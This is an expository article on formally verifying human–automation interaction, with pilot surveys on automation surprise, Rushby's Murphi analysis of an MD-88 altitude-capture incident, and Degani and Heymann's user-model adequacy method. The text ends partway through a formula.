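# Formal verification of human–automation interaction: finding mode confusion and automation surprise by proof and exhaustive search

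## Modes, surprises and what it means to verify them

Formal verification of human–automation interaction uses mathematical proof and exhaustive computer search to find situations in which an operator would misjudge what a machine is doing or about to do. Researchers have applied it mainly to aircraft autopilots, but also to medical pumps, cars and software. The work began in the 1990s, after psychologists had documented how often airline pilots lost track of what their automation was doing. Its tools came from fields such as computer hardware design, where engineers use them to show that a circuit will behave as specified.

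A mode is a setting of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input or event. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer selects the video recorder and starts a film. The telephone rings, she presses "mute", and nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode and muting is a television command. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so she can tell which mode it is in only by remembering the last mode button she pressed.

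Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the machine is in one mode while it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its operator did not expect, whether or not the operator had mistaken its mode. Some airliners, for instance, store the cruise speed and the descent speed on separate pages of the flight computer. A pilot who lowers the cruise speed but forgets to lower the descent speed finds the aircraft accelerating at the start of the descent, even though it is in the mode he thought it was in.

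Researchers use the terms "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" loosely. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, class mode confusion as a type of automation surprise, while Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013), in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, treat it as a cause of surprise. Most of the difficulty goes away if confusion is defined as a state of the operator's beliefs, which can last for hours unnoticed, and surprise as an event. Surprise also differs from startle, which Landman (2017) describes as a more physiological reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus.

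### What pilots did not know about their autopilots

The flight management system of a modern airliner can fly a whole programmed route. Pilots enter the route in advance through a keyboard unit and set immediate targets, such as a heading or an altitude, through a panel of knobs and buttons. In the late 1980s the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

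For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking for detailed descriptions of automation surprises, and got 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had told the autopilot to climb or descend at a fixed rate, the rate had pushed the airspeed out of its target range, and the autopilot had switched to another mode in which the rate could be very different. Such a change, which the operator did not directly command, is called an indirect mode transition. The survey does not show how common these events were, because it asked for anecdotes and only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, but it usefully documents what they looked like. Sarter then watched ten crews in fifteen simulator training sessions and saw the same kinds of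 difficulty late in their training.

Sarter and Woods used the catalogue to design an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had line experience of the 737-300, and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. Tasks, failures and questions were built into the trip, each to test a known weak spot.

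Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations. On this aircraft the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who wants to stop before then must disconnect it, or the throttles will advance again after he pulls them back. When asked just before take-off how they would abort at 40 knots, sixteen left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Later in the flight Sarter and Woods asked how to get out of the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Three pilots could name all three ways and seven could name none. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

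On both points, the twenty volunteers described what they would do but did not have to do it. This probably makes the result harder to dismiss, since a pilot answering a question has more time than one on a runway with a failing engine.

Sarter and Woods traced pilots' trouble with the automation to gaps in their mental models, meaning their beliefs about how the machine behaves, and to displays that gave little sign of what the automation was doing or would do next. Simple devices change mode only when someone tells them to, but the flight management system also changes mode when it reaches a target or when a protection limit takes effect. Its operators therefore have to anticipate mode changes as well as remember the ones they commanded.

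An operator can also activate a mode without realising it, as happened before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, selecting a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previously selected one put the autopilot into a descent mode with the engines at idle, in which programmed altitude limits no longer applied. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within the 200 feet, so he expected no mode change and did not look for one.

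### How often, and what kind of mismatch

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that pilots experience about three automation surprises a year on average. In 90 per cent of the cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and one case led to damage.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used part of the same survey to test two theories against each other. Both theories start from a mismatch between what the operator expects and what he observes, but they differ on what happens to the expectation beforehand. Parasuraman and Manzey hold that an operator who trusts the automation too much stops checking it, so his expectation goes unexamined until he notices contrary evidence. Rankin, Woltjer and Field hold that a crew is always fitting expectation and observation to each other, and is surprised when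 its current understanding can no longer account for what it observes.

If overtrust were the cause, de Boer and Dekker reasoned, a surprise should damage the pilot's trust, and an alarm or a colleague should usually be what reveals it. Neither held. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported no change in their trust. Of the 176 who said how it came to light, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves. (A surprise that nobody noticed could not have entered the survey, which flatters the second figure.)

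The answers about causes are harder to interpret. Sixty-three per cent of the pilots named a system malfunction, which de Boer and Dekker reinterpret as misunderstanding because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. They may be right, but the pilots did not say this. They also report that only 12 per cent of answers named overtrust, against 19 per cent for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. The 12 per cent is 38 of the 315 causes mentioned. Those 38 mentions equal 21 per cent of the 180 events, the base for the malfunction figure. If the 19 per cent also uses the 180 events as its base, the difference disappears. The survey's findings on trust and discovery favour the view that expectations are continually revised, but the survey leaves the question of cause open.

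This matters for verification because anyone who models an operator's expectations for a computer to check must fix them before the search begins. Both theories allow for that, since both centre on a mismatch. But if Rankin and colleagues are right, expectations keep changing, and a model that records them at only one moment cannot show how a crew would recover from confusion.

### Writing down the machine and its user

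The usual notation is the state machine, also called a transition system. It consists of a set of states *S*, a starting state, a set of events *E*, and a set of transitions. Each transition is a triple (*s*, *e*, *s′*), meaning that event *e* takes the machine from state *s* to state *s′*.

An incident from Degani's own driving is a small example. He was driving at 40 miles per hour on a wet night and engaged the cruise control. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his exit, lifted his foot and let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control began to accelerate the car, and he lost control as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

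Andre and Degani describe this system with five levels of control, but three states are enough to reproduce the trouble:

- *Manual*: the driver controls the speed. Pressing "set speed" leads to *cruising*.
- *Cruising*: the machine holds the set speed. Pressing the accelerator leads to *overridden*.
- *Overridden*: the driver is going faster than the set speed. When the car slows to that speed, the machine returns to *cruising* with no command from the driver.

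In this simplified version, from every state the brake leads to *manual* and "set speed" leads to *cruising*. This is a machine model, a formal description of how the machine changes state in response to the operator and events.

The other half of the method is a description of the user. Psychologists can elicit an individual pilot's mental model, but Rushby and colleagues point out that comparing a design with that model gives a result about that pilot. To learn whether a design is prone to confusion, they prefer a generic model taken from training material, since one purpose of a manual is to give operators an adequate picture of the machine. They call this a mental model too. "User model" is a clearer name, because it distinguishes a written, formal description of what the operator is assumed to know from the mental model in a person's head, which may be vague, wrong or half forgotten.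 User models are usually taken from manuals, training or experts.

Suppose a car manual mentions only two states, *manual* and *cruising*, and explains that pressing the accelerator gives control back to the driver. The user model then goes from *cruising* to *manual* when the driver presses the accelerator. When it runs alongside the machine model, it behaves as follows.

| Event | Machine model | User model |
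|---|---|---|
| Start | manual | manual |
| Driver presses "set speed" at 40 mph | cruising | cruising |
| Driver presses the accelerator | overridden | manual |
| Car slows to 40 mph | cruising | manual |

In the last row, the machine is controlling the speed, but in the user model the driver is. The table shows the idea common to the whole field, which is to describe the machine and the user separately, run the two descriptions together on the same events, and look for the point where they diverge. Later work distinguishes several forms of divergence, including error states, where the two descriptions disagree about something that matters to the task, and blocking states, where the machine can do something the user model rules out.

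### Searching every joint behaviour

With three states on one side and two on the other, a person can find the problem by hand. For real systems researchers use model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. The two descriptions together form a composite model, whose states are pairs (*m*, *u*) of a machine state and a user state. The property here might be:

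for every reachable pair (*m*, *u*), if *m* = cruising then *u* = cruising.

The program starts with the pair (manual, manual) and finds every pair that a single event can produce from it. It does the same for each new pair and stops when no new ones appear. The pairs it has collected are the reachable states. In the car, four of the six conceivable pairs are reachable, and one of the four, (cruising, manual), breaks the property. The program then prints the steps that led there (set speed, accelerate, slow down), a sequence called a counterexample. Researchers can replay it in a simulator or show it to a designer, which makes it more useful than a report that only says the property failed.

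Properties can also concern the order of events, for instance that every action must eventually produce visible feedback. Analysts write these properties in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

A simulator runs only the scenarios someone chose, whereas a model checker covers all those the model allows. Rushby and colleagues tried model checking on an MD-88 autopilot that had let an aircraft climb past its assigned altitude. They noted that model checkers could explore many millions of states in a reasonable time. The method is limited by state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of joint states as components are added. Ten independent two-position switches have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

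The alternative to search is theorem proving, in which an analyst derives the property from axioms step by step, with the help of a program. Theorem proving can handle models that search cannot, but it needs highly trained people. Bolton and colleagues judge it less likely to reveal a problem that nobody anticipated, because the analyst guides the proof.

### What the proof is about

Whether or not the search finds a counterexample, the result holds only for the models. Bolton and colleagues warn that an invalid model can yield problems the real system does not have and miss ones it does. Someone can check a counterexample by trying its steps on the real machine. A result with no counterexample is harder to test. It means that an operator who knew exactly what the user model contains and applied it without error would never encounter the divergence being checked for.

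People can forget what they know or fail to use it. If we add the *overridden* state to the car's user model, with the correct transitions, the search finds nothing wrong. But Degani's problem was that he had forgotten, not that the manual had misled him. Similarly, 15 per cent of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment knew what the automatic throttle does during take-off but failed to use that knowledge when asked to abort.

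A modeller can allow for some of this by assuming less about the operator. Andre and Degani gave the driver a complete and accurate model of the cruise control but no memory of his actions, so he had to tell its state from the controls. These looked the same whether the cruise control was on with no speed set or was overridden and ready to re-engage. Without memory, even a perfectly trained driver could not have known whether it would re-engage when he lifted his foot.

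## An MD-88 autopilot that dropped its target altitude

In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Observers recorded five deviations from an assigned altitude. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center called one of them the "kill-the-capture bust". "Bust" is pilots' slang for flying through an assigned altitude.

Two settings of the autopilot matter here. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs:

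- VERT SPD (vertical speed) climbs at a chosen rate, such as 2,000 feet per minute.
- IAS (indicated air speed) climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed.
- ALT HLD (altitude hold) stays at the current altitude.
- ALT CAP (altitude capture) levels the aircraft off smoothly at a target altitude.

The other setting, the capture, limits the climb to the altitude the pilot has dialled in when it is armed. If it is off, an aircraft in VERT SPD or IAS climbs indefinitely. The autopilot, not the pilot, selects ALT CAP. It does so when the capture is armed and the aircraft gets close to the target altitude, and it disarms the capture at the same time.

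The crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and began climbing in VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into VERT SPD with nothing to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed that altitude he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding.

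If the pilot had turned the wheel a fraction of a second earlier, he would only have changed the rate of climb, and the aircraft would still have leveled off at 5,000 feet. The only sign that it would actually keep climbing was a blank window on the mode display where the letters ALT had been.

### Two machine variables and one belief

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed this event with Murphi, a model checker from Stanford University that works from a set of variables and a set of rules for changing them. Rushby's model has three variables:

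- *pitch mode*, which is VERT SPD, IAS, ALT HLD or ALT CAP;
- *armed*, which is true when the capture is armed;
- *belief*, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target altitude.

The first two form the machine model. *Belief* is the user model, based on two ideas a pilot might plausibly hold. One is that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, while the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. The other is that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

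The user model leaves out ALT CAP. This may not cause trouble, since people can operate a machine well without knowing everything about how it works. A pilot might even know about ALT CAP but regard it as only the way the autopilot carries out a capture. The search is needed to determine whether the omission matters.

| Event | Effect on the machine | Effect on *belief* |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD | *pitch mode* changes to the selected mode | none |
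| Pilot presses the ALT button | *armed* flips | flips |
| Aircraft gets near the target | if *armed*, *pitch mode* becomes ALT CAP and *armed* becomes false | none |
| Aircraft reaches the target | if *armed* or in ALT CAP, *pitch mode* becomes ALT HLD and *armed* becomes false | becomes false |

There are no altitudes, speeds or dials in the model. It records that the aircraft is near its target, but not how near.

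The last ingredient is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. The autopilot will stop the climb if the capture is armed, and also if it is already levelling off in ALT CAP. The pilot's belief is therefore correct when

*belief* = (*armed* or *pitch mode* = ALT CAP).

Without the second half of the bracket, Murphi would report a mismatch every time an aircraft began to level off normally.

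Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz desktop computer:

| Event | *pitch mode* | *armed* | *belief* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | false | false |
| Pilot presses ALT | VERT SPD | true | true |
| Aircraft gets near the target | ALT CAP | false | true |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | false | true |

In the third row *armed* and *belief* differ, but the invariant holds because the aircraft is levelling off. The invariant fails in the last row. The same sequence occurred in the simulator, except that the captain also pressed IAS partway through. The counterexample omits that step because the surprise does not depend on it.

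Rushby and colleagues show the same fault in a diagram. They draw the pilot's version of the system with three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The autopilot has four, because its capture can be active in two ways, either armed or in ALT CAP. When they merge those two states, the diagrams differ by one arrow. Selecting VERT SPD or IAS can take the autopilot from "capture active" to "capture not active", which never happens in the pilot's version.

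Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, built his own Murphi model of the pilot and autopilot, and the model failed on the same sequence of events that the simulator had recorded. But Palmer and Rushby both knew what they were looking for. Campos and Harrison (2001), in *Model Checking Interactor Specifications*, object that Rushby built his specification around the sequence that had caused the deviation. The first counterexample is therefore weak evidence that the method would find an unknown problem. Rushby's attempts to repair the autopilot are a better test.

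### Two surprises in the repair

Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already studied the case in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They wrote a formal specification and searched it by hand for features known to mislead operators, finding the indirect transition to ALT CAP and its awkward interaction with the capture. They proposed treating ALT CAP as just a way of flying the last part of the climb, with the capture remaining armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude.

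Rushby made two changes to his rules to model the proposal. Getting near the target still put the autopilot into ALT CAP but no longer disarmed the capture, and any change to ALT HLD now disarmed it. He ran Murphi again and got a new counterexample with only two steps. The pilot arms the capture, then presses the altitude hold button, which disarms the capture while the pilot believes it is still armed.

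The repair had introduced this surprise, since pressing altitude hold in the original model did not affect an armed capture. Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's specification, so his translation had not caused it. Leveson and Palmer had not reported the problem, though they had warned that their repair might interfere with other autopilot functions.

Several behaviours seemed reasonable to Rushby, and he chose to let altitude hold suspend the capture without cancelling it, so that the capture would take effect again when the pilot selected VERT SPD or IAS. Murphi then found a third counterexample. The pilot arms the capture, the autopilot enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the ALT button again to cancel. The capture is now off, but the autopilot is still in ALT CAP and levelling the aircraft off.

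The original design had a version of this fault too. Entering ALT CAP disarmed the capture, so a pilot who then pressed ALT to cancel the capture would instead arm it again. Leveson and Palmer's specification had a button that the pilot pushes in or pulls out, which avoids this sequence. Rushby suspected that something similar would still occur, because the button's position could disagree with the autopilot's internal state.

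He saw no obviously best solution, and for simplicity made the autopilot ignore the ALT button during ALT CAP. This time Murphi reported no error, after exploring 7 states and firing 41 rules in 0.23 seconds. Both counts can be checked by hand. VERT SPD, IAS and ALT HLD can each occur with the capture armed or off, which gives six states. ALT CAP now occurs only with the capture armed, so it adds one more. The pilot's belief adds no states because it always matches the machine. Six rules can fire in each state except ALT CAP, where the ALT button does nothing and only five can fire, so the total is 7 × 6 − 1 = 41.

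When Rushby blocked the ALT button during ALT CAP, he also blocked its effect on the pilot's belief. The pilot in the final model therefore knows that the button has no effect in that mode, although the pilot in the original model knew nothing about ALT CAP. A pilot who did not know this would believe that pressing the button had cancelled the capture, and the invariant would fail again. For the repair to work, an airline would have to teach pilots that the button has no effect during ALT CAP, or the manufacturer would have to make this obvious on the panel.

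The invariant also doesn't test whether a design is pleasant or even sensible to use. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might make the autopilot "ping-pong" between pitch modes. With the capture still armed close to the target, the autopilot could return to ALT CAP as soon as the pilot selected VERT SPD. Rushby's search would not report this as an error even if it repeated forever, because the pilot would correctly believe throughout that a capture was in force.

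Still, the two later counterexamples are a partial answer to Campos and Harrison. Neither was in Palmer's account of the simulator flight, and careful readers of a specification had not reported the one about altitude hold. They were also quick to find, since the models had between 7 and 14 states across all the versions and no run took more than 0.25 seconds. Rushby says that changing a rule, rerunning the search and reading the result takes minutes. Models this small give little evidence of how the method would cope with a full autopilot, and for that he relies on the record of model checking in hardware and protocol design.

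It is unclear how far the counterexamples apply to real aircraft. Rushby wrote his specification to explain a technique, and he says he has "no idea" whether it accurately represents the DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. He also does not know what the real autopilot does when a pilot presses altitude hold with the capture armed. Only the first counterexample matches something a crew experienced, and the others concern designs that existed only on paper.

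### A pilot who misremembers

The pilot in the model so far has a perfect memory. David Dill, whose group developed Murphi, suggested adding a forgetful one. Rushby did so with a rule named "whoops", which can fire at any moment and flips *belief* to its opposite. This represents a pilot who misremembers whether the capture is armed, rather than one who simply forgets. As expected, Murphi then found numerous errors.

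To compensate, Rushby gave the repaired autopilot a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before every action, the pilot now looks at the light and sets *belief* to match it. In Rushby's view, belief and machine need to agree only after the pilot acts, so that the pilot can predict the consequences. Rushby therefore replaced the invariant with assertions, conditions that Murphi tests only at a given point in a rule, and put one at the end of each pilot action. Murphi found no errors, although the autopilot still had to ignore the ALT button during ALT CAP.

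This neatly shows that a search can test a display as well as a mode, but it underestimates pilot error in two ways. First, a pilot can be surprised without taking any action. If the capture is off but he wrongly remembers arming it and waits for the aircraft to level off, the aircraft climbs through its target altitude and no assertion is ever tested. Palmer's captain also discovered his mistake while watching the altitude rather than pressing a button.

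The other is that the pilot looks at the light and acts in one indivisible step. According to a lecture slide headed *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot in the simulator looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the mode display, then reached for the wheel, and the mode changed while he was reaching. The original autopilot already had a display that showed whether the capture was armed. If we assume, as Rushby does, that its pilot looks and acts at once, the captain's sequence passes the test, because he sees a blank window, concludes that the capture is off, and selects VERT SPD knowing that the climb has no limit.

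The test would be more informative if it treated the pilot's looking and acting as separate steps. The original autopilot would then fail on the captain's sequence, because the capture could disarm itself after he had looked. The repaired autopilot would pass, because getting near the target altitude no longer changes whether the capture is armed. This suggests that the change to the mode logic helps a hurried pilot more than the light does.

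### Refutation and loose rules

Rushby describes his method as refutation rather than verification, because he looks for possible surprises and doesn't try to prove that there are none. He needs to model only the autopilot's mode changes and one plausible set of pilot expectations to find a surprise worth investigating. Proving that the autopilot never surprises its pilots would require a faithful model of the autopilot and of everyone who might fly it.

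He takes advantage of this by leaving the rules looser than physics allows. In his model an aircraft can reach its target altitude and then get near it, or get near it several times in a row. These impossible sequences may produce false alarms, in which case the analyst adds detail to rule the sequences out. But they cannot make the search miss a real fault, because stricter rules would only remove sequences. If the loose model has no violation, neither does any stricter version of it.

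That reasoning works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and Rushby's invariant is one of them. The reasoning does not work for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, because a stricter rule might remove the step that makes it happen.

Although Rushby calls the method refutation, a search that finishes without finding an error also proves that the invariant holds, but only for these rules and this user model.

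### Why the expectation is a state machine

Leveson and Palmer described the pilot's expectation as a cause and effect, in which arming the capture eventually leads to acquiring the altitude and holding it. The word "eventually" suggests a formula in temporal logic, which is what model checkers normally test, but Rushby gives two reasons for not writing one. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off unless he cancels the capture first, a condition that is hard to express in temporal logic. The formula would also link an autopilot setting to an event in the outside world, so the model would need to include altitude and climbing. Putting the expectation in a second state machine avoids both difficulties, because cancelling a capture is then just another transition and the property to check only compares modes.

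Campos and Harrison did write the formula. They modelled the same autopilot for a model checker called SMV, reduced altitude to the whole numbers from 0 to 5, and allowed three climb rates: up, level and down. Their property was roughly:

always, if the aircraft is below the target and the capture is armed, then eventually the aircraft is at the target and in ALT HLD.

After 167 seconds, SMV produced a counterexample in which the pilot keeps switching between climbing and descending, so the aircraft never reaches the target altitude. Campos and Harrison thought this artificial, though it raised the question of how the autopilot handles such changes. They weakened the formula so that it would also hold if the aircraft descended at some point. The next counterexample was the kill-the-capture sequence.

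So Rushby overstates the case when he calls it "generally difficult or impossible" to put such expectations into temporal logic. But the exercise supports much of his complaint. The model had to include altitude, the first answer was a distraction, and Campos and Harrison concede that even their original formula was somewhat weaker than what the pilot expects. The revised formula is weaker still, since an aircraft can overshoot its target and still satisfy it by coming back down later. The running times also support his complaint, though they come from different tools and very different models.

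The formula does have the advantage of being about whether the aircraft reaches its altitude, which is what the pilot and the air traffic controller care about. Rushby's invariant is only about modes, so an aircraft climbing too fast to level off in time would satisfy it while the capture remained armed.

### Whose expectation is it?

The search compares the autopilot with a mental model the analyst made up, because nobody can read an operator's actual one. Rushby accepts this limitation, but he is judging designs and not individual pilots, so plausible, generic expectations are enough for him. He thinks human-factors specialists should find these easy to suggest.

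Analysts can build some user models without guessing what users think. For example, they can turn an instruction manual into a state machine and check whether the manual describes the system accurately. They can also check the user model for one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against the autopilot of another, such as the A340, to see what pilots moving to the second aircraft would need to unlearn.

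Rushby also makes a bolder argument, that if a design is bad enough, any plausible mental model of it will fail, so it hardly matters which one the analyst picks. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) argues this for a different autopilot, whose behaviour depended on a value it never displayed to the pilot. No user model built from the displayed information could predict what that autopilot would do.

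The MD-88 does not support this bolder reply. Its mode display showed both the pitch mode and whether the capture was armed. A pilot who knew that ALT CAP disarms the capture, and who kept track of the display, could have predicted everything in Rushby's model. Adding that knowledge to the user model takes only one more state, and the search then finds nothing wrong with the original autopilot. The result for the MD-88 depends on the choice of user model, so answering the objection requires evidence that pilots think the way the chosen model assumes.

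Some evidence supports Rushby's user model, in which an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. The captain said that the capture "didn't arm", when in fact it had armed and then disarmed itself. Someone who held that model would naturally explain the aircraft's failure to level off this way. According to Campos and Harrison, Palmer also noted that similar problems often appeared in reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents. This evidence makes the model a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show how many MD-88 pilots shared it. Finding that out would take a survey or an experiment like the one Sarter and Woods ran on the 737.

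## An autopilot whose response to a new altitude could not be predicted

An MD-88 pilot who knew how the capture worked and watched the mode display could have predicted whether the climb would stop. Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, studied another airliner's autopilot, whose behaviour could not always be predicted this way. When a pilot dialled in a new altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, the aircraft sometimes went to that altitude and sometimes kept climbing without limit. The outcome could depend on a number that no instrument displayed.

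Degani and Heymann described the problem informally in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* (1999). They and their colleagues gave a longer account in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000), and Degani and Heymann published the full method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). Rushby's invariant compared one belief with one autopilot, whereas Degani and Heymann define when any display and any manual are good enough for a given task. They also take their user model from the manufacturer's training material.

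### Machine, task, user model and interface

The method uses two state machines, a machine model and a user model, together with a task specification and an interface. The task specification defines what the operator must be able to do or know. The interface determines which of the machine's events the operator can see and which of them look the same to him.

How much an operator needs to know depends on the task. Degani and Heymann describe a machine that starts in state 1 and, when the operator presses a button, ends in state 5. It goes through state 2 if a certain condition is true and through state 3 if it is false. If the task is only to reach state 5, a user model with a single arrow from 1 to 5 is adequate, though it leaves out most of the machine. But suppose state 2 does something dangerous, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight. The task is now to reach state 5 through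 state 3, so the operator needs to know that the condition exists and to see whether it is true. Displaying the condition does not help an operator who has never heard of it, because he will not connect it with what the machine does.

The analyst defines a task precisely by dividing the machine's states into groups, called specification classes, and the operator must be able to tell these classes apart. He may confuse states within a class, as long as this never leads him to mistake which class the machine is in.

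The method assumes that an analyst can formally describe the machine, the task and the user's knowledge, and that the controls allow the user to carry out every task. It also assumes that the machine is deterministic, so that a given event in a given state always has the same result. Any unpredictability that the analysis uncovers must then come from what the user does not know or cannot see.

### Running the models together

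Degani and Heymann represent the interface by sorting the machine's events into three groups:

- *Observed* events appear on the display and have the same name in the user model.
- *Masked* events look alike to the operator. Two or more of them share one name in the user model, as when a single dashboard lamp lights up for several different engine faults.
- *Unobserved* events appear neither on the display nor in the user model.

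Let Π(*σ*) be what the operator sees of an event *σ*. For an observed event this is *σ* itself, for a masked event it is the shared name, and for an unobserved event it is nothing, written ε.

The composite model is called the masked synchronous product. "Synchronous" means the two models move together. Suppose the machine is in state *q*, the user model is in state *p*, and event *σ* takes the machine to *q′*.

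- If *σ* is observed or masked, the user model needs a transition from *p* with the label Π(*σ*). If that transition leads to *p′*, the composite model moves from (*q*, *p*) to (*q′*, *p′*).
- If *σ* is unobserved, the composite model moves from (*q*, *p*) to (*q′*, *p*). The machine has changed state and the user model has not.

The analyst searches the reachable pairs for two faults. In an error state, the machine and the user model are in different specification classes. In a blocking state, the machine can do something for which the user model has no transition. If neither is reachable, the user model and interface are adequate for the task. A blocking state means that the user model describes the machine incorrectly, whatever the task, while an error state shows only that the model is inadequate for this task.

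### A five-state example

Degani and Heymann illustrate the method with a machine that has states 1 to 5 and a user model with states A, B and C. The simplified version below has fewer transitions, some of them redrawn, but fails in the same way. The operator needs to know whether the machine is in state 4, so the specification classes are {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4}. States A and B belong to the first class, and C belongs to the second.

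| Event | Machine model | User model |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 | A→B, B→A |
| α | 1→4, 5→2 | A→C, B→B |
| β | 2→4 | B→C |
| γ | 2→5, 4→1 | B→B, C→A |
| μ (unobserved) | 2→3 | none |

Most short runs go well. From the starting pair, 1A, event α leads to 4C and γ leads back. From 2B, event β also leads to 4C, and γ leads to 5B. But δ takes the machine round a loop of three states while the user model alternates between two, and after three δ events they are out of step:

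| Event | Joint state |
|---|---|
| Start | 1A |
| δ | 2B |
| δ | 3A |
| δ | 1B |

Nothing is wrong yet, since 1 and B belong to the same class. If α comes next, the machine moves to state 4 and the user model stays in B. The pair 4B is an error state. If δ comes next instead, the pair is 2A, which is a blocking state because the machine can perform β or γ and the user model allows neither.

An operator in a blocking state may see something he believes to be impossible and realize he is wrong. But the only visible event that can follow the error state 4B is γ, which the user model permits in B, so the operator carries on without noticing that the machine has been in state 4.

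Relabeling B as a member of the other class is not enough, because B occurs with each of the five machine states in the composite model, and either label is wrong for at least one of them. The same is true of Degani and Heymann's own composite model, which has eleven joint states.

Changing where α leads does not work either. If α took the user model from B to C, the pair 1B would lead correctly to 4C. But after δ and γ the pair is 5B, and α would then take the machine to 2 and the user model to C, which is another error. From B, α would need to have two different results, and the operator cannot tell which one to expect.

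A different model with three states does pass. Call its states P, Q and R:

- P stands for machine states 1, 2 and 3. Event δ leaves it unchanged, γ leads to Q, and α or β leads to R.
- Q stands for state 5, and α leads back to P.
- R stands for state 4, and γ leads back to P.

The composite model now has only five joint states (1P, 2P, 3P, 4R and 5Q), none of which is an error or blocking state. The new user model is no larger than the old one. It works because it does not follow the δ loop, which the task does not require, and has a separate state for the one place where α has a different effect. Heymann and Degani later devised an algorithm that finds such models automatically.

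This model could still mislead an operator. In P he believes that β is available, but the machine performs it only in state 2. The check doesn't catch this because it requires the user model to allow everything the machine can do, but doesn't require the machine to be able to do everything the user model allows. Later researchers used a stricter condition that rules out this mismatch.

### The airliner's vertical modes

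None of the three publications names the airliner. The machine model came from extensive sessions in a flight simulator, with support from the aircraft's manufacturer, and covers only how the autopilot controls climbs, descents and level flight.

Pilots set a target altitude with a knob and a rate of climb or descent with a wheel. They can select three modes. *Hold Altitude* and *Vertical Speed* work much like ALT HLD and VERT SPD on the MD-88, and *Change Level* climbs or descends to the target altitude at a constant airspeed. The autopilot automatically engages a fourth mode, *Capture*, near the target, as the MD-88 does with ALT CAP.

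The machine model has six states because Vertical Speed and Hold Altitude each appear twice. In Vertical Speed, the aircraft may be heading for the target altitude, where it will level off, or flying away from it, with nothing to stop the climb or descent. The mode display reads "Vertical Speed" in both cases.

Degani and Heymann describe an altitude as *ahead* of the aircraft if the aircraft is flying towards it and *behind* if the aircraft is flying away from it. In a climb, ahead means higher and behind means lower. If a pilot climbing in Vertical Speed mode turns the knob to an altitude behind the aircraft, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit. Pilots call this "killing the capture". Palmer used the same name for the MD-88 incident, although in that case the captain moved the vertical speed wheel. According to Degani and colleagues, many pilots do not know the rule and have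 been surprised by it. Better training could solve this problem, because a pilot who knows the rule can compare the target with the current altitude, and both are displayed.

In Capture mode, the autopilot compares the new target with the altitude at which Capture began, which Degani and Heymann call the capture-start altitude, instead of with the aircraft's current altitude. If the new target is ahead of the capture-start altitude, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed with that target set, and the aircraft will level off there. If the new target is behind the capture-start altitude, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed with no target, and the aircraft keeps climbing.

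Capture-start varies from one climb to the next. In simplified form, Capture begins at a distance *d* from the target, where

*d* = *v*² / (2*Ng*).

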